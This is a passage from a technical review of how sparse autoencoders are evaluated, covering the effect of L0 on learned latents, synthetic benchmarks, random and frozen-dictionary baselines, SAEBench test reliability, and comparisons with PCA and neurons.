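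Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this effect. The first covers two features and two latents, only one of which may fire. If the features ever occur together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them. In the paper's example, the first feature occurs alone on 40% of samples and with the second on another 40%. The correct dictionary has an error of 0.4, and a mixture with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has an error of 0.154. (An even better dictionary keeps the first latent correct and points the second along the sum of both features, which gives no error at all. This is absorption, since the second feature never occurs alone.)

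The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with one latent per feature, the same directions in its encoder and decoder, and no biases. Let A be the event that latent i fires and feature j is active, but feature j's latent doesn't fire. If latent i tilts toward feature j, the expected error changes at a rate of

−2 P(A) E[mᵢ mⱼ | A]

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the features' strengths. The strengths are positive, so the error falls whenever A has a non-zero probability. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and gradient descent will leave it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this happen in a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2. They started an SAE at the exact solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, and its latents drifted into mixtures.

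The theorem doesn't fully explain the mixtures. In the five-feature model, one feature was correlated with the other four. The latents for those four contained a positive amount of the first feature's direction when the correlation was positive, a negative amount when it was negative, and none when it was zero. But the theorem predicts positive mixing in all three cases, as long as the features sometimes occur together. A remark in the paper attributes the negative mixing to the sign of E[mᵢ mⱼ | A], but that expectation can't be negative because both strengths are positive.

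The decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out, probably explains the difference. The bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every sample, so a tilted latent only has to correct the departure from that average. Suppose the missing feature has an average strength of 0.4 over all samples. If its average is 0.6 when a certain latent fires, the error falls when that latent tilts toward the feature, but if its average is 0.2, the error falls when the latent tilts away.

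Negative mixing could affect many latents in a language model, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect such mixtures partly explain why steering a model with SAE latents often gives disappointing results.

A low L0 early in training can also do lasting damage. An SAE whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, whereas one whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 found the correct features.

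### Estimating the best L0 for a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that can be computed from the dictionary alone, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary directions. This average rises when many latents contain some of the same feature. For example, two latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the 50-feature model, the diagnostic was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when they represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions, which made the feature directions overlap.

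They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. On both models, the similarity between latents rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best near an L0 of 200 at sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a property of a text from just a few latents. The probing tests covered more than 100 properties.

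Most of the public SAEs in their survey have an L0 below 100. If the correct L0 is about 200, most published equal-L0 comparisons fall in the range where a correct dictionary could score worse than an incorrect one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report several limits of the diagnostic. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve is nearly flat over a long stretch above an L0 of 200, and its lowest point lies in that stretch. They therefore looked for the bend where the curve starts to rise, and they consider the diagnostic better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. It matches probing performance less well at high L0. It also requires training SAEs at many values of L0, and their method for finding the best value during a single run needed a lot of tuning on language models.

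A low similarity doesn't show that the directions are right either. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, so a random dictionary would also score well.

The probing results may also suggest an L0 that is too high. Chanin notes in a later paper that sparse probing doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often, because the classifier can set its own threshold. In that paper's synthetic data, latents matched the true directions as well or better as L0 rose from 15 to 45, but the F1 score, which also counts false firings, fell for four of the five designs. In the first-letter study from the previous section, F1 was best at an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer. An L0 of 200 may therefore suit someone who wants accurate directions but be too high for someone who wants latents that fire only when their feature is present.

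### Methods with different best L0s

The best L0 can also differ between methods. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents were least similar to one another at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. These values come from the similarity diagnostic rather than from peaks in probing performance, so the gap is only suggestive. The methods differ more clearly at higher L0, where JumpReLU's latents stayed less similar to one another and did much better at probing than BatchTopK's.

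At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. BatchTopK uses a single threshold, which can be too low for one latent and too high for another. The researchers suspect that JumpReLU does better because it has a separate threshold for each latent.

Suppose method A recovers 80% of the true features at an L0 of 200 and 74% at 275, while method B recovers 76% at 200 and 80% at 275. If 80% is the best result for each, the methods are equally good. But a comparison at 200 favours A by 4 points, and one at 275 favours B by 6.

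TopK may need a higher L0 than BatchTopK on the same data. The true L0 is an average, so some samples have more active features than that. A TopK SAE with k = 11 has to leave three features out on a sample with 14, and the second theorem then applies even though k equals the true L0. BatchTopK can use extra latents on that sample. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't train TopK SAEs.)

The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. In the 50-feature model, SAEs with 25 latents had the cleanest latents near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are active on average. If a narrow SAE and a wide one have the same L0, at least one of them may be far from its best L0.

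Researchers can compare each method at its own best L0 as well as at a shared L0. Finding the best L0 requires a measure of latent quality other than reconstruction error, because reconstruction error keeps falling as L0 rises.

### Fidelity and recovery on SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench is a much larger synthetic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active per sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed it to include the main complications they expect in language models. A few features are common and most are rare. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. The features also have random correlations and overlapping directions. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, too few to give every feature its own.

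The benchmark scores latents in two ways. The first pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize total cosine similarity, then averages the similarity over the pairs. The second treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computes an F1 score from its firings.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one by one, explained the most variance, so anyone picking a design by its frontier would have picked them. But they scored poorly on both measures of latent quality. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both but explained relatively little variance.

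This pattern held across different correlations, firing rates and hierarchy depths. The benchmark may still favor Matryoshka SAEs, because it contains so much hierarchy, which they are designed to handle. Even they reached an F1 of only about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised classifiers trained directly on the activations. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect the features, but the SAEs don't extract all of it.

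Matching pursuit's lead in fidelity seems to come from overlap between directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap, matching pursuit explained more variance even though its latents got worse, while the other designs explained less.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the error left after a few steps is unrelated to any feature, and the dictionary has 4,096 random directions. In 768 dimensions, the closest direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the leftover error, so adding that latent removes about 1.6% of it. In 256 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.22 and the latent removes 4.8%. Matching pursuit can make this gain at every step because it compares the whole dictionary with whatever error remains. An ordinary encoder computes all its pre-activations at once from the original activation, so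 it can't select latents based on the leftover error.

Correlated features can also raise fidelity while making latents worse. When the researchers strengthened the correlations at a fixed L0 of 25, variance explained rose for every design except Matryoshka, while F1 fell slightly. We would expect this if SAEs reduce error by mixing correlated features.

### High variance explained with few features recovered

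Matching the true L0 doesn't guarantee that an SAE learns the right latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both width and L0 matched the data.

In one version, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, so they would have tied in an equal-L0 comparison. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%.

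The features' frequencies largely explain the gap between these two figures. The experiment drew each frequency from a log-uniform distribution between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·², so the most frequent 9% of features produce about 59% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% produce almost 99%. The SAEs recovered mainly the most frequent features, so they could explain most of the variance without finding the rest. Variance explained is therefore very weak evidence about whether an SAE has found rare features, which may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

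Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because three of the designs did even worse when every feature was equally common. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

This seems hard to reconcile with *Sparse but Wrong*, where BatchTopK perfectly recovered all 50 features at the true L0. A major difference is the number of features per dimension.

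| Synthetic data | Dimensions | Features | Features per dimension | Active on average | Typical false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Wrong*, 50 features | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 11 | 0 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 21 | 34 | 0.21 |
| *Sanity Checks* | 100 | 3,200 | 32 | 20 | 0.45 |

The last column estimates the typical false match, which is how strongly an absent feature's direction matches the activation only because it overlaps with the directions of active features. For random directions and active features of strength 1, this is the square root of the ratio of active features to dimensions. If the directions are perpendicular, there are no false matches, and an encoder can tell which features are present. With a typical false match of 0.45, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would match the activation more strongly than 1, the strength of a feature that is present.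 Only 20 features are present, so even an encoder with the exact feature directions would often choose the wrong latents.

SynthSAEBench has nearly as many features per dimension, but far fewer are active relative to the number of dimensions. By the same estimate, an absent feature would match that strongly in only about one sample in 60. This is consistent with the supervised classifiers' high scores there.

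Crowding makes recovery harder but not impossible. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them from the same crowded space where BatchTopK recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's fixed count of active latents, which leaves fewer other ways to reconstruct the activations, but they don't test that explanation directly. They found no similar advantage for TopK on real activations, where it too did little better than versions with frozen random parts.

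The TopK result also limits what we should conclude from the theorem in *Sparse but Wrong*. Roughly half the samples in this experiment have more than 20 active features, so a TopK SAE with k = 20 has to leave some out. It still recovered nearly every feature, perhaps because the features fire independently and the decoder bias can supply the average contribution of the features it leaves out.

### Quality scores on language models

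SAEBench results on language models resemble the synthetic ones. Matryoshka SAEs score well on the benchmark's quality measures despite weaker reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly.

Chanin checked how reliable six of the tests are, first by running each one five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The last column of the table gives the smallest score difference that is unlikely to be noise when two SAEs are each tested once.

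| Test | What it measures | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | Detecting 113 text properties | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | Changing one fact about an entity without changing others | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | Predicting a latent's firings from a description | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | Detecting text properties in 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
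| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Removing a classifier's bias | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Damaging one classifier without damaging others | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Some differences between SAE designs are smaller than the thresholds for the noisier tests. The random training seed adds more noise, which Chanin measured by training four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best for each seed.

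The tests also give similar rankings only when the SAEs are very different. For two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, the average rank correlation between scores was 0.44. For the four similar Matryoshka variants it was 0.08, so the rankings were almost independent.

Squared error was much steadier than the sae-probes and autointerp scores. Across the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, its spread was 14 times as large as its fluctuation from one training checkpoint to the next, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes and 1.8 times for autointerp. This is a practical reason to keep using frontier plots, but a steady measure doesn't necessarily show which SAE has better latents.

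To check whether the scores track real quality, Chanin built versions of three of the tests for SynthSAEBench and applied them to 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well latents matched the true directions when an SAE had room to learn at least some of the tested features. Spurious correlation removal did much worse. Its standard version, with 10 latents, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Scores on this test and on targeted probe perturbation could also get worse as an SAE trained for longer, and Chanin recommends against using either test.

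Even the more reliable tests may miss part of what people mean by a good latent. Chanin shuffled the dictionary directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent still fired on the same tokens but pointed in another latent's direction. The sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the autointerp score stayed at 0.790. These tests depend only on when latents fire, so they can't show that one SAE has better directions than another. The score on RAVEL, which uses the directions to edit the model's activations, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

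We can have some confidence in large reversals of the order on a frontier plot, such as the one between Matryoshka and matching pursuit, especially because synthetic data with known features shows the same pattern. A narrow win on one SAEBench score from one training run is weak evidence against that order.

### The same L0 and error with different information

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves that codes with equal L0 and equal error can preserve different information. The proof is about linear readouts, which are regressions that predict some quantity from the activations. The paper fits each readout on the original activations and again on the reconstructions, then compares the predictions.

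Suppose two examples have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one active latent per example and have a total squared error of 0.25. We then fit a ridge regression, which shrinks its weights to avoid overfitting, with a target of 1 on the first example and 0 on the second. With a penalty of 0.5 on the squared weights, it predicts 0.5 for the first example from the original activations, 0.69 from the first SAE's reconstruction and 0.5 from the second's. If we swap the targets, only the second SAE's reconstructions change the predictions. The proposition guarantees that such a pair exists for any strength of the ridge penalty.

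This example is weaker evidence against equal-L0 comparisons than it may seem. Both SAEs have the same dictionary and the same active latents, so refitting the magnitudes would make both reconstructions exact. The proposition therefore doesn't show that either SAE has better latents.

The paper's experiment on GPT-2 small is closer to a real comparison. It used three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each and an L0 of about 31. One SAE in each pair had an extra loss term that discouraged changes to linear readouts. This term reduced the distortion of readouts on new activations by 10.6% to 11.4%, while squared error fell by at most 0.31%. On a frontier plot, the two SAEs in each pair would appear at almost the same point.

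The improvement was an average over many possible readouts, and the SAE with the extra term did clearly better on about two-thirds of randomly chosen ones. The improvement also didn't extend to individual latents, since a similar pair of SAEs on a Pythia model showed no improvement when probes could use only a few latents. An SAE can therefore preserve more information at the same L0 and error without having latents that are easier to use.

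### Where the frontier order agrees with latent quality

Fidelity is still some guide to latent quality. On SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK and JumpReLU have similar fidelity, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that their latents are about equally good. With deeper hierarchies, L1 SAEs did poorly on both fidelity and latent quality. As a single SAE trains, its squared error and its sae-probes score generally improve together.

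Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench. The recovery score is the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| SAE | Variance explained, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
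| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At k = 20, the designs rank in the same order by variance explained and by recovery. At k = 100, only JumpReLU and BatchTopK swap places, and they are nearly tied on both scores. But Matryoshka comes last in this table, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it had the best latents on the same benchmark. The two teams used different training settings and different recovery scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also adapted the loss that revives dead latents to suit Matryoshka SAEs, and this change helped most at low L0. So even with known features, a design's rank can depend on how well the researchers tuned it.

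The frontier order seems most trustworthy when two SAEs have similar encoders and training constraints, and one fits the data better. It is least trustworthy when one design can reduce error in a way the other can't, as matching pursuit does, or gives up some fidelity to get better latents, as Matryoshka does. Many new designs do one or the other, so their place on a frontier plot is weak evidence about their latents until researchers have also tested the designs on data with known features.

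## Comparing sparse autoencoders with PCA, neurons and random dictionaries

An SAE takes much more work to train and label than a simpler decomposition such as principal component analysis (PCA), so researchers also check whether it performs better. Matching L0 is harder in these comparisons than between two SAEs. An SAE with an L0 of 16 selects 16 latents for each token, but PCA with 16 components uses the same 16 for every token, and the neurons in most language models are almost never exactly zero.

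### What L0 means for each method

PCA finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Rank-k PCA, or fixed PCA, subtracts the mean activation and keeps the coefficients on the first k directions. Its L0 is k, and every component it keeps has a firing frequency of 100%. The coefficients can be negative, so one component can represent what would otherwise take two latents with opposite directions. Adaptive PCA uses the same directions but keeps the k largest coefficients on each token, whichever directions they belong to.

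Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible. The usual algorithm, FastICA, first reduces the data to the top k principal components and then only changes the axes within that k-dimensional space. ICA with k components therefore reconstructs the activations exactly as well as rank-k PCA, so comparing their fidelity at equal L0 can't show whether ICA's axes are more meaningful.

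Clustering replaces each activation with the centre of the nearest cluster, so L0 is 1 regardless of the number of clusters. A TopK SAE with k = 1 is similar but more flexible, since it can also scale its chosen direction.

The table shows how much information the choice of parts conveys when the activations have 64 dimensions.

| Method | Parts available | Parts used | Bits from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
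| Fixed PCA | 64 | 16, always the same | 0 |
| Adaptive PCA | 64 | 16 | 49 |
| Clustering | 1,024 | 1 | 10 |
| SAE or random dictionary | 1,024 | 16 | 116 |

An SAE's choice of 16 out of 1,024 directions conveys about 116 bits, by the binomial formula used earlier for width. Fixed PCA always uses the same components, so it conveys none of these bits, but the signs of its coefficients add 16. If the size of each coefficient takes 7 bits, the SAE's code has 112 + 116 = 228 bits and fixed PCA's has 112 + 16 = 128. With 228 bits, PCA could keep 28 components instead of 16.

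Neurons with a ReLU activation are often exactly zero, so we can count the active ones directly. Smooth functions such as GELU almost never output exactly zero, so a literal count gives an L0 equal to the number of neurons. Researchers therefore have to apply a threshold or a top-k rule, and their choice can change the result.

Suppose four neurons have activations of 3, 2, 0.5 and −0.1, and their output weights are perpendicular vectors of length 1, 1, 8 and 1. L0 is 4 with no threshold, 3 with a threshold of 0.2 and 2 with a threshold of 1. Keeping the two largest activations drops the third and fourth neurons. The third contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the output, so the squared error is 16.01. Keeping the two largest contributions drops the second and fourth neurons instead, and the squared error is 4.01.

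### Selection and learning in a small example

By a standard theorem, rank-k PCA has the lowest squared error of any method that uses the same k directions on every token. An SAE can therefore beat fixed PCA at equal L0 only by using different directions on different tokens. How much it gains depends on how good the directions in its dictionary are.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of token, with activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These have length 1, point 120° apart and average to zero. The variance is the same along every axis, so we can use the horizontal and vertical axes as the principal components. At an L0 of 1, the results are:

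| Method | Squared error on the three tokens | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed PCA | 0, 0.75, 0.75 | 50% |
| Adaptive PCA | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 83% |
| SAE with three latents | 0, 0, 0 | 100% |

Adaptive PCA improves on fixed PCA only because it selects which components to use for each token. The SAE improves on adaptive PCA because its directions fit the data and because it has three directions in a two-dimensional space.

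A random dictionary is another way to separate the two gains. Researchers fix an SAE's decoder at random directions and train the rest as usual, so the encoder still learns which directions to use on each token. If a fully trained SAE with the same width and L0 reconstructs better, the difference comes from learning the directions.

### Satellite-image embeddings

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used all of these baselines on AlphaEarth and Tessera, models that summarize a year of satellite images as one vector for each 10-metre pixel of land. AlphaEarth's vectors have 64 dimensions and Tessera's have 128. The table gives variance explained at an L0 of about 16, with 1,024 directions in the random dictionary and in each SAE.

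| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Original dimensions, same 16 on every pixel | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Original dimensions, 16 chosen per pixel | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Fixed PCA or ICA | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive PCA | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Frozen random dictionary | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The original dimensions are the equivalent of neurons here, and their score depends heavily on how they are selected. They do far worse than fixed PCA if every pixel has to use the same 16, but slightly better on AlphaEarth if each pixel can use its own 16. A paper could report either result as a comparison at an L0 of 16.

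BatchTopK leads fixed PCA by 0.28 on AlphaEarth. The random dictionary gets 0.08 of this from selection, and the other 0.20 comes from learning. On Tessera, the random dictionary and fixed PCA are nearly tied, so almost all of BatchTopK's 0.40 lead comes from learning.

Adaptive PCA alone closes 67% of the gap between fixed PCA and BatchTopK on AlphaEarth and 50% on Tessera. These estimates of selection's contribution differ from those obtained with a random dictionary because selection helps more when the available directions are good, and principal components are much better directions than random ones. The share of BatchTopK's lead attributed to selection therefore depends on the baseline. Researchers can use the random dictionary to measure what learning adds at a given width, and adaptive PCA to measure how much they could gain without training an SAE.

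The random dictionary also had a small disadvantage on AlphaEarth. Benson and colleagues fixed its decoder bias at zero, so it had to use active latents to represent the data's mean, while the trained SAEs learned a bias and PCA subtracted the mean. AlphaEarth's vectors have length 1 and a variance of about 0.895, so the squared length of their mean is about 0.105. This disadvantage is too small to explain the trained SAEs' lead, but it could matter in a close comparison with PCA.

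A random dictionary is also much harder to beat in a space with few dimensions than in one with many. With 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions, the best match for a typical vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.39 and removes 15% of its squared length. In 768 dimensions, the similarity falls to about 0.12 and the best match removes only 1.3%. This helps explain the random dictionary's weak results on Copernicus-FM, another set of satellite embeddings, which has 768 dimensions. At an L0 of 16, the random dictionary explained 12% of the variance there, compared with 68% for PCA and 87% for the SAE.

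The same study shows that sparsity alone can make latents look specific. Benson and colleagues sorted the classes on published maps into 20 groups, such as forest and cropland, and counted how many groups each dimension, principal component or latent could help to detect. The median was 12 for the original AlphaEarth dimensions and 9 for the principal components. In a Matryoshka SAE, 88% of latents matched at most one group, compared with 89% in the random dictionary.

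The reason is that a latent which is usually zero has to fire on at least 30% of a group's pixels to count as a match, and the average latent fires on only 1.6% of all pixels. Most latents therefore match nothing, including 80% of those in the Matryoshka SAE. Specific latents also weren't better detectors than the original dimensions. When the researchers picked the most specific matching part for each group, the original dimensions had an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the SAE latents.

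### PCA baselines on language models

Delisle and Tan compared TopK SAEs with fixed and adaptive PCA on nine language models. They set PC1 aside because it would otherwise dominate the score, and gave each PCA method 64 coefficients outside PC1. The table gives FVU outside PC1. Its SAEs were trained on activations with PC1 removed, so all three methods have the same budget. The last column gives the share of the FVU gap between fixed PCA and the SAE that adaptive PCA closes.

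| Model | Dimensions | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | Gap closed by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.115 | 56% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.150 | 47% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.138 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.226 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.204 | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.212 | 32% |
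| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.208 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.233 | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.276 | 23% |

The SAE wins on every model. Standard SAEs, which also have to represent PC1 with their 64 latents, beat both PCA methods as well.

Selection closes a smaller share of the gap as the number of dimensions grows, and the satellite results fit this pattern. With 16 coefficients, a quarter of AlphaEarth's dimensions, selection closes two-thirds of the gap. With 64 coefficients, only 1.6% of Llama's dimensions, it closes less than a quarter. One likely reason is that activations in a large space vary along thousands of axes, so even the best 64 principal components for a token miss a lot. The SAEs also have four times as many directions as PCA, so the rest of the gap reflects a larger dictionary as well as better directions.

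Even so, extra bits can't easily explain the SAE's lead over adaptive PCA. On GPT-2, the choice of 64 out of 3,072 latents carries about 445 bits. Adaptive PCA's choice of components carries about 314 bits and their signs add 64, for a total of 378. If the size of each coefficient takes 7 bits, adaptive PCA could make up the difference by keeping about 70 coefficients instead of 64, but six more wouldn't lower its FVU from 0.362 to anywhere near the SAE's 0.138. The comparison with fixed PCA is less balanced, because fixed PCA could keep about 112 components for the same number of bits.

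### Frozen baselines on Gemma 2 2B

Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines to test the metrics as well as the SAEs. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents at L0s of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. Each SAE had three partly random counterparts:

- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
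- The soft-frozen decoder lets the dictionary directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The soft-frozen design came from the observation that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its dictionary directions had hardly moved. At the end of training, it explained 86%.

The next table shows BatchTopK results at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Probing is sparse probing accuracy with one or five latents, and editing is the RAVEL score.

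| Design | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, directions matched to the data's covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

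On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on all four kinds of metric, but this is true only if we pick the best baseline for each metric. The soft-frozen decoder comes close on reconstruction, interpretability and editing, but its probing accuracy with five latents is the lowest in the table. A fully frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is much worse at reconstruction and editing.

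The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along any feature perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 reflects a lot of learning. If nine such latents fire with a value of 1, and each has a component of 0.6 along the same feature, together they contribute 5.4 along that feature. Their random parts mostly point in different directions, so they add up to a length of only about 2.4.

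Results with tighter limits support this reading. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned component can be at most 0.31, but variance explained still rose from the frozen decoder's 0.430 to 0.691, closing over 60% of the gap to the fully trained SAE. Small learned changes to the directions evidently improve reconstruction a great deal.

### What the near-equal scores imply

When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on those firings, as Chanin's shuffling test showed, so they can't detect whether the dictionary directions are random. The frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for these metrics. It did worse than the trained SAE, with a one-latent probing accuracy of 0.638 instead of 0.721 and only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. It still did much better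 than chance, perhaps because some of the 73,728 random directions line up with the concepts in the test.

RAVEL's editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, while the fully frozen decoders score only about 0.06 above it. At layer 19, every design, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Edits at that layer probably have little effect, and if so, the near-tie can't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

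Across three model layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were also significantly better than their frozen counterparts in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per design, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

Near-equal scores are therefore stronger evidence about the metrics than about SAEs. If a random dictionary gets the same score as a learned one, the score can't show whether the learned directions are right. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and examining the gap on each metric separately.

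### SAE latents and neurons

Researchers who compare latents with neurons often sample some of each and score how interpretable they are. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, did this with 100 latents and 100 neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus, the automated judge, scored the latents significantly higher. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) ran a blinded study in which an immunologist judged 20 latents and 20 neurons from each of two models of gene activity. The latents were again more interpretable, although the expert and an automated test both failed to interpret nearly half of them.

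Sampling latents and neurons at random doesn't equalize their sparsity. In the gene-activity SAEs, the average latent fires on 1.6% of inputs (80 of 5,000 latents are active per input in one SAE and 8 of 500 in the other), while a typical neuron may respond to almost every input. Since rare firing alone made random latents look specific in the satellite study, it may also explain some of the latents' advantage over neurons. Researchers could test this by pairing each latent with a neuron, setting a threshold so that the neuron fires equally often, and scoring both.

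Some SAE latents correspond to individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests for this in SAEs with 262,144 latents and k = 64, trained on the output of an MLP, the part of a model layer that contains the neurons. A latent counted as a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 with the same neuron's output direction. These latents made up 4.4% of the total but produced 19% of all firings, or about 12 of the 64 active latents on an average token.

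These latents were also far more stable than the others. When the researchers trained a second SAE from a different random seed, 83% of the neuron-like latents reappeared, compared with 1.2% of the rest. An SAE's fidelity at equal L0 can therefore come partly from directions the model already provides. A neuron baseline would show how much the other latents add. Since so few of those reappeared, there is reason to doubt that the model uniquely determines most of them.

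Neuron baselines are also rare in research on circuits, the sets of connected units that produce a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that nobody knows how much SAEs improve on neurons for this purpose. It criticizes an influential 2025 study for testing only neurons thresholded by activation, without also applying that study's gradient-based tracing method to neurons. An activation threshold can exclude important neurons, as in the four-neuron example, where a weakly active neuron had the largest effect. The 2026 paper's own neuron circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily, so a good neuron baseline wouldn't make SAEs unnecessary.

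Counting active units isn't enough for circuits either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the SAE with an L0 closest to 100 at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. Over 26 layers, that is about 2,600 active latents per token, while the model has 239,616 neurons. The method also adds each SAE's reconstruction error back into the model to keep its output unchanged. L0 doesn't include this error term, which can carry information that the latents miss.

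### What to hold fixed

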